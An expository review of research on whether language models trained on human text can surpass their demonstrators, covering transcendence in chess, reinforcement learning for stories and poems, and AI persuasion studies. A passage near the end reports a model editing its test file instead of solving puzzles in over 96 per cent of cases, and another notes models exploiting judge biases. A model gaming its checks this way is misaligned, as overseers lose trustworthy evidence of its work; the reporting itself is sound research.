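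Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made this question precise in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained to imitate a group performs better than every member of it, not just better than the group's average.

### Why a perfect copy is only average

Suppose there are k experts, and expert i answers a question x with the answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A reward, r(x, y), measures how good each answer is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test questions. The reward only defines what "better" means, and the model never receives it during training. Transcendence occurs when

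R(model) > the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)

Zhang and colleagues first consider an ideal imitator with unlimited examples and no limit on what it can represent. They also assume that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question. The model with the lowest cross-entropy loss then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities, so its reward is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

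A model that perfectly imitates a group of people gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best person's score. If three writers score 30, 50 and 70 on a test, a model that imitates all three will average 50. A larger network or more examples of the same kind would not change this.

### Lowering the temperature

In this setting, a model can beat the best expert only if it doesn't answer in the same proportions as the experts. Developers can change the proportions with a parameter called temperature. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose the likeliest answer almost every time.

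Suppose many people answer a long list of questions. On each question, 40 per cent give the right answer, and six wrong answers get 10 per cent each. Different people are right on different questions, so each person scores about 40 per cent overall. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that imitates these people squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.16 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the model is right 0.16 / 0.22, or 73 per cent, of the time.

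Now suppose 40 per cent are still right, but 45 per cent repeat the same myth and five other wrong answers get 3 per cent each. The table compares the two cases.

| Temperature | Right answers when errors are scattered | Right answers when 45% repeat one myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

A slightly lower temperature helps even in the second case, because it removes the rarer errors. But as the temperature falls further, the model gives the myth more often and the right answer less often. The largest GPT-3's answer about broken mirrors in TruthfulQA shows how a common superstition can replace the right answer in this way.

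Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always choosing the likeliest answer would beat the best expert. They describe this choice as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the usual one, but both give the same result at temperatures near zero.

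They also prove that two kinds of expert always satisfy the condition. The first is a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks an answer at random. The right answer is still the most likely one, so a model can beat this expert by avoiding the random mistakes.

The second case is a group of specialists who each know one subject and guess on the others. Suppose there are ten specialists, and each question has five possible answers. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so the right answer gets 28 per cent of the votes and each wrong answer gets 18 per cent. If all ten subjects come up equally often, each specialist also scores 28 per cent on the whole test. A model that always gives the group's most common answer would score 100 per cent.

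### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure how strong players are. They trained small networks of 50 million parameters each on games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. The networks learned by predicting the written record of each game one character at a time, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

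To measure the networks' own ratings, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Stockfish played no part in training the networks.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. But at a temperature of 1, neither beat the best players it had learned from. The third network did not beat the players it had learned from, whatever the temperature.

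The first network improved mainly in a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 of its games at the low temperature and used Stockfish to compare each move with 100 moves that the network might have made at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average, but in some positions by more than 5 percentage points. The network chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 per cent of the time at the low temperature, up from 22.6 per cent at a temperature of 1. Large gains in a few positions make sense if weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

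To explain why the third network did not improve on its data, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in about 3,000 common positions for each group. Moves varied most in the group rated up to 1000 and least in the group rated up to 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not simply play like a player rated 2000 who makes them. If stronger players tend to miss the same things, their votes won't correct those errors.

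This explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The experiment also doesn't rule out that about 1500 is the highest rating a network of this size can reach without a board. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

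Zhang and colleagues also found that language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result doesn't demonstrate transcendence in language.

### Selecting and combining what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model relies on different people for different subjects. In skill generalization, it combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could.

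Skill selection works if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time about their own subject and 10 per cent of the time about the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions about each subject, both score 50 per cent. If each of them writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text perfectly is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time, so it beats both of them without any change in temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question.

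For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence at ordinary temperature requires

average over questions of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the two experts' rewards on a question, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the text on that question. The product is positive when the better expert has written more. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on every question. If both experts had written the same amount about every question, it would be zero, and the copy would score 50 per cent.

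To test the three routes, the researchers invented a world of facts about people, places and occupations, using fictional names so that no model could have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated writers, each with some true and some false beliefs, produced paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete facts. They used GPT-2, except in the generalization test, where they used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

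| Route | What the training text needs | What each writer knew | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Writers make different mistakes | 20% of the facts | Over 80%, with 100 writers |
| Selection | Writers say more about what they know | 1% or 10% of the facts | Nearly 100%, with enough writers |
| Generalization | Facts that fit together, and examples of how to combine them | None of the test answers | 34% |

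The denoising result again depended on a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model was right about as often as the individual writers. In the selection test, accuracy rose as the writers kept more closely to subjects they knew.

Generalization was much harder. In this test, one writer might know which town a composer was born in, and another might know which country the town is in. The model had to name the country where the composer was born, although no writer knew both facts. It had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly. Shortcuts based on which names and relations appear together could reach 20 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples of combined facts, but they ran out of examples at 80,000. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts raised accuracy to 37 per cent, but rewording the examples of combined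 facts had no effect.

The model did much better, getting over 60 per cent right, when it could first write down the intermediate fact, such as the name of the town. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into skill selection, because some writer knows the answer to each step.

These simulations show that all three routes are possible, but not how much each one contributes to ordinary language models. Real writers' mistakes are less independent than those simulated in the denoising test, and real writers sometimes write about subjects they don't understand. The researchers call for tests in more realistic settings.

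They also say that their taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would learn to do something that nobody in its training text could do, even by pooling their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond those of human experts. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that prediction relies on existing data, whereas people form theories that can contradict the data they have, and then run experiments that produce new data. If they are right, a model that only predicts existing text lacks a step that discovery requires. A system that can test its ideas and learn from the results would not have this limitation.

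### Prose, translation and advice

The experiments used chess and invented facts, so applying their results to prose, translation and advice requires further argument. Existing comparisons between models and people don't settle the question. The fine-tuned GPT-4o beat trained writers at imitating famous authors, but it had learned from the famous authors' books, not the trained writers' work. OpenAI's imitation-only summarizer did slightly worse than the Reddit summaries it learned from. This is some evidence against transcendence, but it comes from only one way of training on hurried summaries.

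Averaging should help most when people make different mistakes but agree on the right answer. Spelling is the simplest case, since almost everyone misspells some words but most people spell any particular word correctly. A model that follows the majority can therefore spell better than nearly all of them. The same applies to grammar and many facts. This may partly explain why models made so few language errors so early.

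Translation benefits in the same way when one translator misreads a word that most would understand. But a sentence has many good translations, and when probability is divided among them, a bad translation can be the most likely one. Suppose that 80 per cent of translators understand an idiom and divide equally between eight good versions, each starting with a different word. The other 20 per cent all give the same word-for-word translation. Each good version then has a probability of 10 per cent and the bad one has 20 per cent, so a model that imitates these translators at a temperature near zero always gives the bad one.

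A prompt may help by selecting which people the model imitates. Professional translators probably write more of the text in published bilingual books than people who know the language poorly. A prompt that looks like the start of such a book should therefore make a good translation more likely.

Averaging may make prose worse. Suppose 40 writers out of 100 describe a face as "white as a sheet" and the other 60 each invent a different comparison. A model that imitates them would give the cliché a probability of 40 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent. At a low temperature it would always produce the cliché, even if the best comparison was one of the other 60. Voting removes ideas that only one person had, whether they are good or bad. It can therefore make a model more correct than most writers without making it as original as the best ones.

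A higher temperature would let through more unusual comparisons, but also more mistakes, and the model can't distinguish a mistake from a good idea by rarity alone. For style, selection is probably more useful than voting, since training on a single author's books makes that author's unusual choices common.

A model that gives the most common advice should avoid errors that vary from person to person, such as misremembered doses of a medicine, but not a widely shared myth about diet. Even when that advice is right for most people, it may be wrong for the person asking.

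Selection should work well for advice on subjects that non-experts rarely write about, such as the rules for filing a patent. It should work less well for diet or relationships, because non-experts write about these constantly. Tone might still help a model distinguish the claims in a clinical guideline from those in a casual post.

Generalization could be especially valuable because good advice often depends on combining facts from different sources. One page may mention that a medicine makes skin sensitive to sunlight, and another that a particular mountain is very sunny in March. A model that combined these facts could warn a skier who takes the medicine, even if neither writer had considered that case. But a model may have learned both facts and still fail to connect them, as in Abreu and colleagues' experiment and the car-wash example.

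### Can predicting a text be harder than writing it?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different reason to think that human ability is not a limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a number followed by its two prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer could have chosen 89 and 97 first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right has to work out the primes from their product, which is much harder, and no known method is practical for very large primes.

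Yudkowsky gives several more realistic examples. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what they observed in an experiment, whereas a model has to predict it. Similarly, a journalist can report an event that nobody could have foreseen. Some writers also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

This argument is compatible with the proof that a perfect copy is only average, because the proof compares the model with the experts' text rather than with their abilities. A page of correctly factored numbers would earn full marks for factoring, although its writer never had to factor anything. A perfect copy would match the page, so it could factor numbers that the writer couldn't.

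The same could happen with advice. Suppose someone describes the noise their boiler made and then adds that an engineer found a faulty pump. The writer knew the cause because the engineer had told them, but the model has to predict "pump" from the description. Enough posts like this could teach it to diagnose boilers better than the people who wrote them, though this works only where the text records outcomes.

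The main objection is that training a model on a difficult task does not guarantee that it will learn to do the task. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player receives an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing remarkable. Christiano agrees that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than people, but he points out that GPT models are nowhere near perfect prediction.

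Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, also accepts that prediction isn't capped at the human level. He objects to Yudkowsky's claim that a GPT model's task is harder than "being an actual human", because brains also predict what their senses will receive, and people could improve at that indefinitely too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison between models and people. Kulveit thinks the important question is what a system with limited resources will learn. For example, people haven't learned to predict lottery numbers, even though they would benefit from it.

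Sometimes text does not contain enough information for a model to work out what produced it. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) derives upper limits on how well any system can infer a speaker's meaning from words alone. In one test, models had to identify pronouns, including ones that speakers had left out. The theoretical limit was 94 per cent accuracy, but large language models did not do much better than a baseline of 85 per cent. The same problem could arise in the boiler example if a faulty pump and a faulty valve make the same noise.

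Human mistakes are another test of the argument. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who can play a person's errors without being as error-prone as that person. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that models scored almost perfectly on memory tasks that 50 people had also taken, so they had not inherited human forgetfulness. But they also imitated it poorly when asked to, and GPT-5.4 was no better at this than less advanced models. Their scores came closer to human scores when they had to summarize the material in four chunks and answer from the summary alone. So the models did better than people on these tasks without being able to predict people's errors accurately.

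Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay also disagreed about chess. One, who writes as titotal, argued that a model trained on human games would be predicting what a champion such as Magnus Carlsen would play, and would lose badly to a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that if each record named the winner before listing the moves, a user could prompt the model with "white wins" and get stronger play than by asking for a typical game. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Decision Transformer, whose users could similarly get better results than the best example in its training data by asking for a high level of performance. In answer to Shlomi, titotal said that a model prompted with the winner would still be matching patterns in human games.

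Christiano also makes a distinction that is more relevant to writing and advice. A model could predict how a news story will end, or predict what a person would write while reasoning through the question step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. Christiano expects the second method to work better for most economically valuable tasks. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues fits his view, since their model combined facts much more successfully when it wrote down the intermediate step.

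## What happens when reinforcement learning is applied to these skills?

Reinforcement learning can make a small model's stories, poems and chat replies better than imitation alone does, but the stories and poems still lose most comparisons with human ones. It can also make a model's writing more uniform. AI now outperforms expert humans at persuasion, but it is unclear whether models learned this from rewards.

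Google's 2016 translation experiment used a reward that counted matching words, and human raters saw no benefit. Newer methods use human text in other ways, partly to teach reasoning. Writing down intermediate steps helps a model combine what it knows. But a novelist, for example, publishes a chapter without the notes for it, so a model trained by imitation has no notes to copy. With reinforcement learning, a model can write its own notes and be rewarded when they help.

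### A reward from the real next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan chapters of novels. They bought 30 books published in or after 2024, which the model was unlikely to have processed in pretraining, and used 22 of them for training. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model receives an outline of the story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
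2. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. A second copy of the model, whose parameters never change, calculates how probable the author's real chapter is with the plan and without it.
4. The first model receives a reward if its plan made the real chapter more probable.

The calculation uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. "She poured the tea" had a total loss of 9.21 nats over four tokens before training, so its perplexity was 10. Afterwards it was 7.6. The improvement due to a plan is

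improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

By this measure, the tea sentence improved by 24 per cent. Plans for novels produce much smaller improvements, so the full reward of 1 required an improvement of only 2 per cent. Improvements between 1 and 2 per cent received 0.9, those between 0.05 and 1 per cent received 0.5, and anything lower received 0. A 2 per cent improvement is about 0.02 nats per token, but over a chapter of 2,000 tokens it adds up to 40 nats.

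The reward measures only how well a plan predicts one author's choices, so a plan with a better twist than the author's could receive no reward. No person or program reads the chapters that the model writes during this training. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the task, calls the reward a proxy. Gurung and Lapata assumed that plans that better predict real chapters would also lead to better new ones, and they tested this with human judges who worked in creative writing.

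The judges preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5 per cent of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from at most 20 comparisons, so the second could easily be due to chance. The size of the improvement in perplexity correlated only weakly with the judges' preferences (0.33).

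The plans helped most with qualities that a plan doesn't directly control. The judges preferred the trained model's chapters to chapters written without a plan about 80 per cent of the time for creativity and for language, but only 53 per cent of the time for plot and 47 per cent for characters. In early tests, they almost always preferred the real chapters to any model's.

Gurung and Lapata also trained a model to imitate the chapters directly. It did worse than the model they started from and often repeated itself. They had only 1,004 chapters for training and expect that imitation would work better with many more. The fine-tuned GPT-4o that convincingly imitated famous authors supports this, since it learned by imitation alone. But it learned from short passages, and a model has more chances to start repeating itself in a much longer chapter.

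### A critic that looks for the expert

Cai and colleagues presented a different method, RARO, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It needs only questions and expert answers:

1. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, receives this answer together with the expert's. It reasons about which one the expert wrote, and may declare a tie.
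3. The critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert's answer. The model earns 1 point for its own answer if the critic mistakes it for the expert's.
4. A tie earns each role slightly more than half a point in most of the experiments.

In the mathematics experiment, for example, the critic earned 0.55 points for declaring a tie. Guessing between two answers earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure of its choice. This keeps it from rewarding the model at random once the two answers become hard to tell apart.

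In principle, RARO has the same goal as imitation training. Li and Liu's formula implies that a certain reward would make a model answer exactly as people do, and RARO tries to learn such a reward from examples. In theory, RARO raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the model's, and these changes cancel out once the model answers as the experts do. RARO differs from ordinary imitation in letting the model find its own reasoning. Ordinary imitation would have to add up the probability of the expert's answer over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many.

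Cai and colleagues tested RARO on general mathematics problems, poetry and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For poetry, they had GPT-5 write a short request for each of about 40,000 human poems. GPT-5 also scored each of the model's poems out of 100 and compared it with the human poem that the request was based on. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

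| Training method | Countdown: solved | Mathematics: solved | Poetry: score | Poetry: wins against human poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Reward from a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

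RARO beat the best method without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, 8.2 on mathematics and 19.1 in poetry win rate. The method in the third row uses rewards similar to Gurung and Lapata's, but they barely helped with poems. One possible reason is that a plan does little to help predict a poet's exact words, while a chapter's synopsis narrows down the wording more.

The Countdown and mathematics results are weaker evidence about human text than the poetry result. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and the researchers checked its solutions and discarded every puzzle it failed to solve. In mathematics, the "expert answers" were final answers from an answer key, without any working. Training with a real verifier also worked better than RARO on both tasks. It scored nearly 9 points higher in mathematics and needed fewer training steps on Countdown.

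The critic was also much better at judging mathematics than poetry. Cai and colleagues had the trained model answer each question several times and used the critic to choose the best answer in a knockout tournament. With 16 attempts, this raised the mathematics score from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. In poetry, it helped a smaller model but left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate unchanged at 25.0 per cent. Training was also less stable for poetry, and the rewards of both roles fluctuated.

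A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text may learn to recognize style instead of quality. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar tried to prevent this for questions with a definite answer in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained their critic to treat a model's reasoning as good if it reached the expert's answer and bad if it didn't, and to reject expert reasoning into which they had inserted errors. The resulting reward beat imitation in seven of nine settings, counting the best of three versions each time. On school mathematics problems with solutions written by people, one model's accuracy rose from 70.1 per cent with imitation to 85.8 per cent with the reward. But a poem has no final answer to match, so this method does not carry over to writing.

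### Combining a check with human examples

Damani and colleagues used human examples to supplement a check instead of replacing it. In their method, VARL, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish human outputs from the model's. The reward is

reward = pass × probability that a person wrote it

where "pass" is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. A failed attempt therefore earns nothing, however human it looks.

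The bug-fixing experiment used unit tests as the check. Training on the tests alone produced programs that passed, but the model often rewrote the programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the model's edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The researchers point out that if correctness were easy to learn from human fixes, the discriminator would have worked as a verifier.

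RARO's critic did work as a partial verifier in mathematics, perhaps because it saw the expert's answer and reasoned before deciding. Without the reasoning step, it rated every comparison a tie. VARL's discriminator judged each program without a correct one for comparison and without writing out any reasoning. Demonstrations may therefore contain more information about correctness than a model learns by imitating them, but extracting that information seems to require a capable judge.

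Stories can't be checked with unit tests, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, choose between the trained model's story and a popular human story from Reddit written for the same prompt. The trained model's story passed if Gemini chose it. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, still far below the 50 per cent that would mean equality.

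### How rewards reduce variety

Training on Gemini's verdicts alone, without the discriminator, produced stories that won slightly more often than VARL's but were much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of the human stories. About 30 per cent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from every other method's stories.

Reinforcement learning has this effect because it favours whatever scores higher, whereas imitation preserves the proportions of different kinds of writing in human text. Li and Liu's formula, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward / β), shows that a small difference in score can remove most of a model's range. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's stories are ominous, and that the reward is how often a judge prefers a story to a human one, which is 52 per cent of the time for ominous stories and 50 per cent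 for others. With β at 0.01, the strongest penalty that Damani and colleagues tried, the optimal model would make 45 per cent of its stories ominous. Without a penalty, it would make all of them ominous.

OpenAI used the same kind of penalty to stop its summarizer from drifting into a strange dialect, but in the story experiment the penalty preserved variety poorly. Even when the penalty was strongest, the stories were less like human ones than VARL's were, and they won less often. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty adds up differences token by token, while tone and plot are properties of the whole text. For example, a story can be gloomy even if it consists entirely of ordinary words in a likely order.

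VARL's discriminator can detect overuse directly. An ideal discriminator gives a feature the score h / (h + m), where h is how often it occurs in human texts and m is how often it occurs in the model's. The more often the model uses a feature, the less reward it gets for using it. If 10 per cent of human stories and 50 per cent of the model's are ominous, an ominous story scores 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, while any other story scores 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64.

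When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, which made the model's stories swing between long and short. The researchers got better results by having Gemini summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. This measure of "human-like" therefore depends on which features a language model includes in the summary.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants, and measured variety in only one model. They show that a reward can narrow a model's writing and how it does so, but not how much of the sameness in commercial models comes from rewards.

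### How far to trust model judges

Language models judged the poems and stories in these two experiments, and such judges often disagree with people about writing. Random errors would pull every result towards 50 per cent. The human poems and stories won nearly all comparisons with the untrained models' work, so the judges evidently had little trouble detecting differences that large.

A shared bias is a more serious concern. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever the judge prefers, even if the judge prefers it for a bad reason. Damani and colleagues reduced this risk by using one company's model for training and another's for the final evaluation, but the two models may share the same biases. GPT-5.5 labelled about 30 per cent of the stories from judge-only training as overwritten, yet that method won most often in its comparisons. The overwritten stories may have been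 the ones that lost, or GPT-5.5, like Gemini, may favour the kind of prose it labels as a fault.

RARO did not use GPT-5 as a reward for poetry, and its learned critic compared the model's poems only with human ones, so the model had less opportunity to exploit GPT-5's preferences. This makes the rise from 5.9 to 25.0 per cent somewhat more convincing than a similar rise after training on a model's verdicts, though no panel of readers confirmed it. Gurung and Lapata did ask people, but had too few comparisons to measure small differences.

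Another experiment by Damani and colleagues shows how a model can exploit a flaw in the check used to train it. They gave a model number puzzles and an editable file that tests its solutions. When trained on the test result alone, the model edited the test instead of solving the puzzle in more than 96 per cent of cases. VARL reduced this to 1 per cent and raised genuine success from 20 to 60 per cent, because most of the demonstrations didn't alter the file and the discriminator learned to recognize tampering. A judge's bias toward ominous stories is a similar flaw, but much harder to find, since nobody has a correct version of the judge to compare it with.

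### What rewards add to imitation

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on the same models. The reinforcement learning used about 7,500 real user requests and a reward model trained on human preferences. The imitation training used 6,000 replies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models wrote out their reasoning before replying, and others replied at once. The table gives scores out of 100 on a creative writing test judged by a model.

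| Model | Before training | Rewards only | Imitation only | Imitation, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, replying at once | 30.2 | 47.5 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 31.8 | 49.0 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, replying at once | 39.1 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 36.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 | 65.7 |

For creative writing, imitation improved results more than rewards did in every comparison. Adding rewards after imitation helped Llama and slightly hurt Qwen. Having the models reason before writing made little consistent difference. However, the models imitated replies from Gemini, a strong commercial model, rather than from people, so those replies also reflected whatever Gemini had learned in its own post-training.

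The ranking of the methods changed on tests of general chat, such as requests for plans or explanations. Training with rewards alone did slightly better than imitation alone for Llama and much better for Qwen, and both models did best with the two combined. Having the models reason before replying added another 3 to 8 points. These tests mostly measure whether a reply gives users what they asked for, and training with a reward model based on people's preferences should be well suited to improving that.

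Rewards for mathematics did not carry over to these skills. Models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing than Bhaskar and colleagues' models of similar size. Further training with the preference reward improved the best of them, but not enough to match Bhaskar and colleagues' models. This fits Karpathy's view that models improve at what laboratories choose to reward.

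The best 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 on creative writing, above GPT-4o's 77.8, which is a reason to be cautious about these scores. A short course of training may have made a small model the better writer, but it is at least as likely that the reward model and the judge give high scores to similar writing.

### Persuasion beyond expert level

The restricted thesis is that ease of checking matters only for learning beyond what human demonstrations show. A model that surpassed the best people at a skill nobody could grade would count against it. Persuasion may be the closest case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments in which either a person or an AI system tried to persuade each of 6,923 participants.

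In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated. They sought strong human opponents. More than 1,100 people competed in a persuasion tournament for places in the first experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

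| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved a little, but not significantly. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

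In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and talking to Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this worked best. That research measured how far conversations changed people's minds, so human reactions did serve as a grader for the choice of prompt. But even picking the best of a hundred strategies conveys less than 7 bits of information, so the models must already have had most of the skill.

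How the models acquired their persuasive skill is much less clear. Their developers may have rewarded persuasive replies unintentionally, since people who compare two answers are likely to prefer the more convincing one. The experiments can't separate the effect of those rewards from what the models learned by imitating arguments in their pretraining text. To do that, someone would have to run the same contest with copies of one model from before and after its training on human ratings.

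A further experiment suggests that the models' advantage came mostly from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and the AI was no more persuasive than people when both made the same number of claims.

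If that explanation is right, the models may have no persuasive technique that people lack. They would be combining the arguments and facts of many writers, which imitation can teach, with a computer's speed. Even the slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with roughly 4 or 5 for the coached debaters, and it only matched their persuasiveness. Its conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 exchanges to the debaters' 4.7. A defender of the restricted thesis can say that AI has exceeded human performance without learning anything beyond human demonstrations. This reply has some force, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because outperforming every expert would no longer show that a model had learned something beyond those demonstrations.

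Persuasion is also easier to grade than it seems. Before-and-after ratings and donations give a number within minutes, and a company with enough participants could collect many thousands of these numbers and average out most of the noise. By Wei's criteria, persuading someone is more verifiable than advising them well, so a developer who used people's reactions as a reward could probably make models even more persuasive.

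Such a reward would not favour the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants' suspicion of being lied to was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had read. The reward would also favour quick effects over lasting ones. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

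## Does the thesis hold only beyond human demonstrations, and what follows?

The verifiability thesis fits the history of prose, translation and advice much better if it is limited to learning that goes beyond human demonstrations. But the limited thesis no longer predicts which skills models learn first, and it is hard to tell where learning from demonstrations ends. Forecasters should ask how well people have documented a task as well as how easily they can check it. Supervision is hardest when neither the demonstrations nor the checks are good enough.

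### Four versions and what they forbid

A thesis is useful only if some possible result would count against it. The claim that AI learns what is easy to check can mean four things, and different results would count against each.

| Version | What it claims | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted thesis | Ease of checking governs all training | Models learning a hard-to-check skill sooner or better than an equally difficult skill that is easy to check |
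| Restricted thesis | Ease of checking governs only learning beyond human demonstrations | A model going far beyond its demonstrations at a task that nobody can check well |
| Signal thesis | Training needs a cheap and accurate signal, which can come from demonstrations or from a grader | Models learning a skill with neither good demonstrations nor a good grader |
| Reliability thesis | Ease of checking governs how reliable a skill becomes and how far it goes, but not how early it appears | A hard-to-check skill, or one that nobody trained against a check, becoming as reliable as the best-checked ones |

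The next table tests these versions. "Allows" means that a version is compatible with the case but gives no reason to expect it.

| Case | Unrestricted | Restricted | Signal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models wrote fluently and translated early | Conflicts | Allows | Fits | Allows |
| Grammar became reliable without a grader | Conflicts | Allows | Fits | Conflicts |
| Models translate French better than Tlingit | Mostly conflicts | Allows | Fits | Mostly conflicts |
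| Advice was plausible before it was reliable | Partly fits | Fits, since text rarely records outcomes | Fits | Fits |
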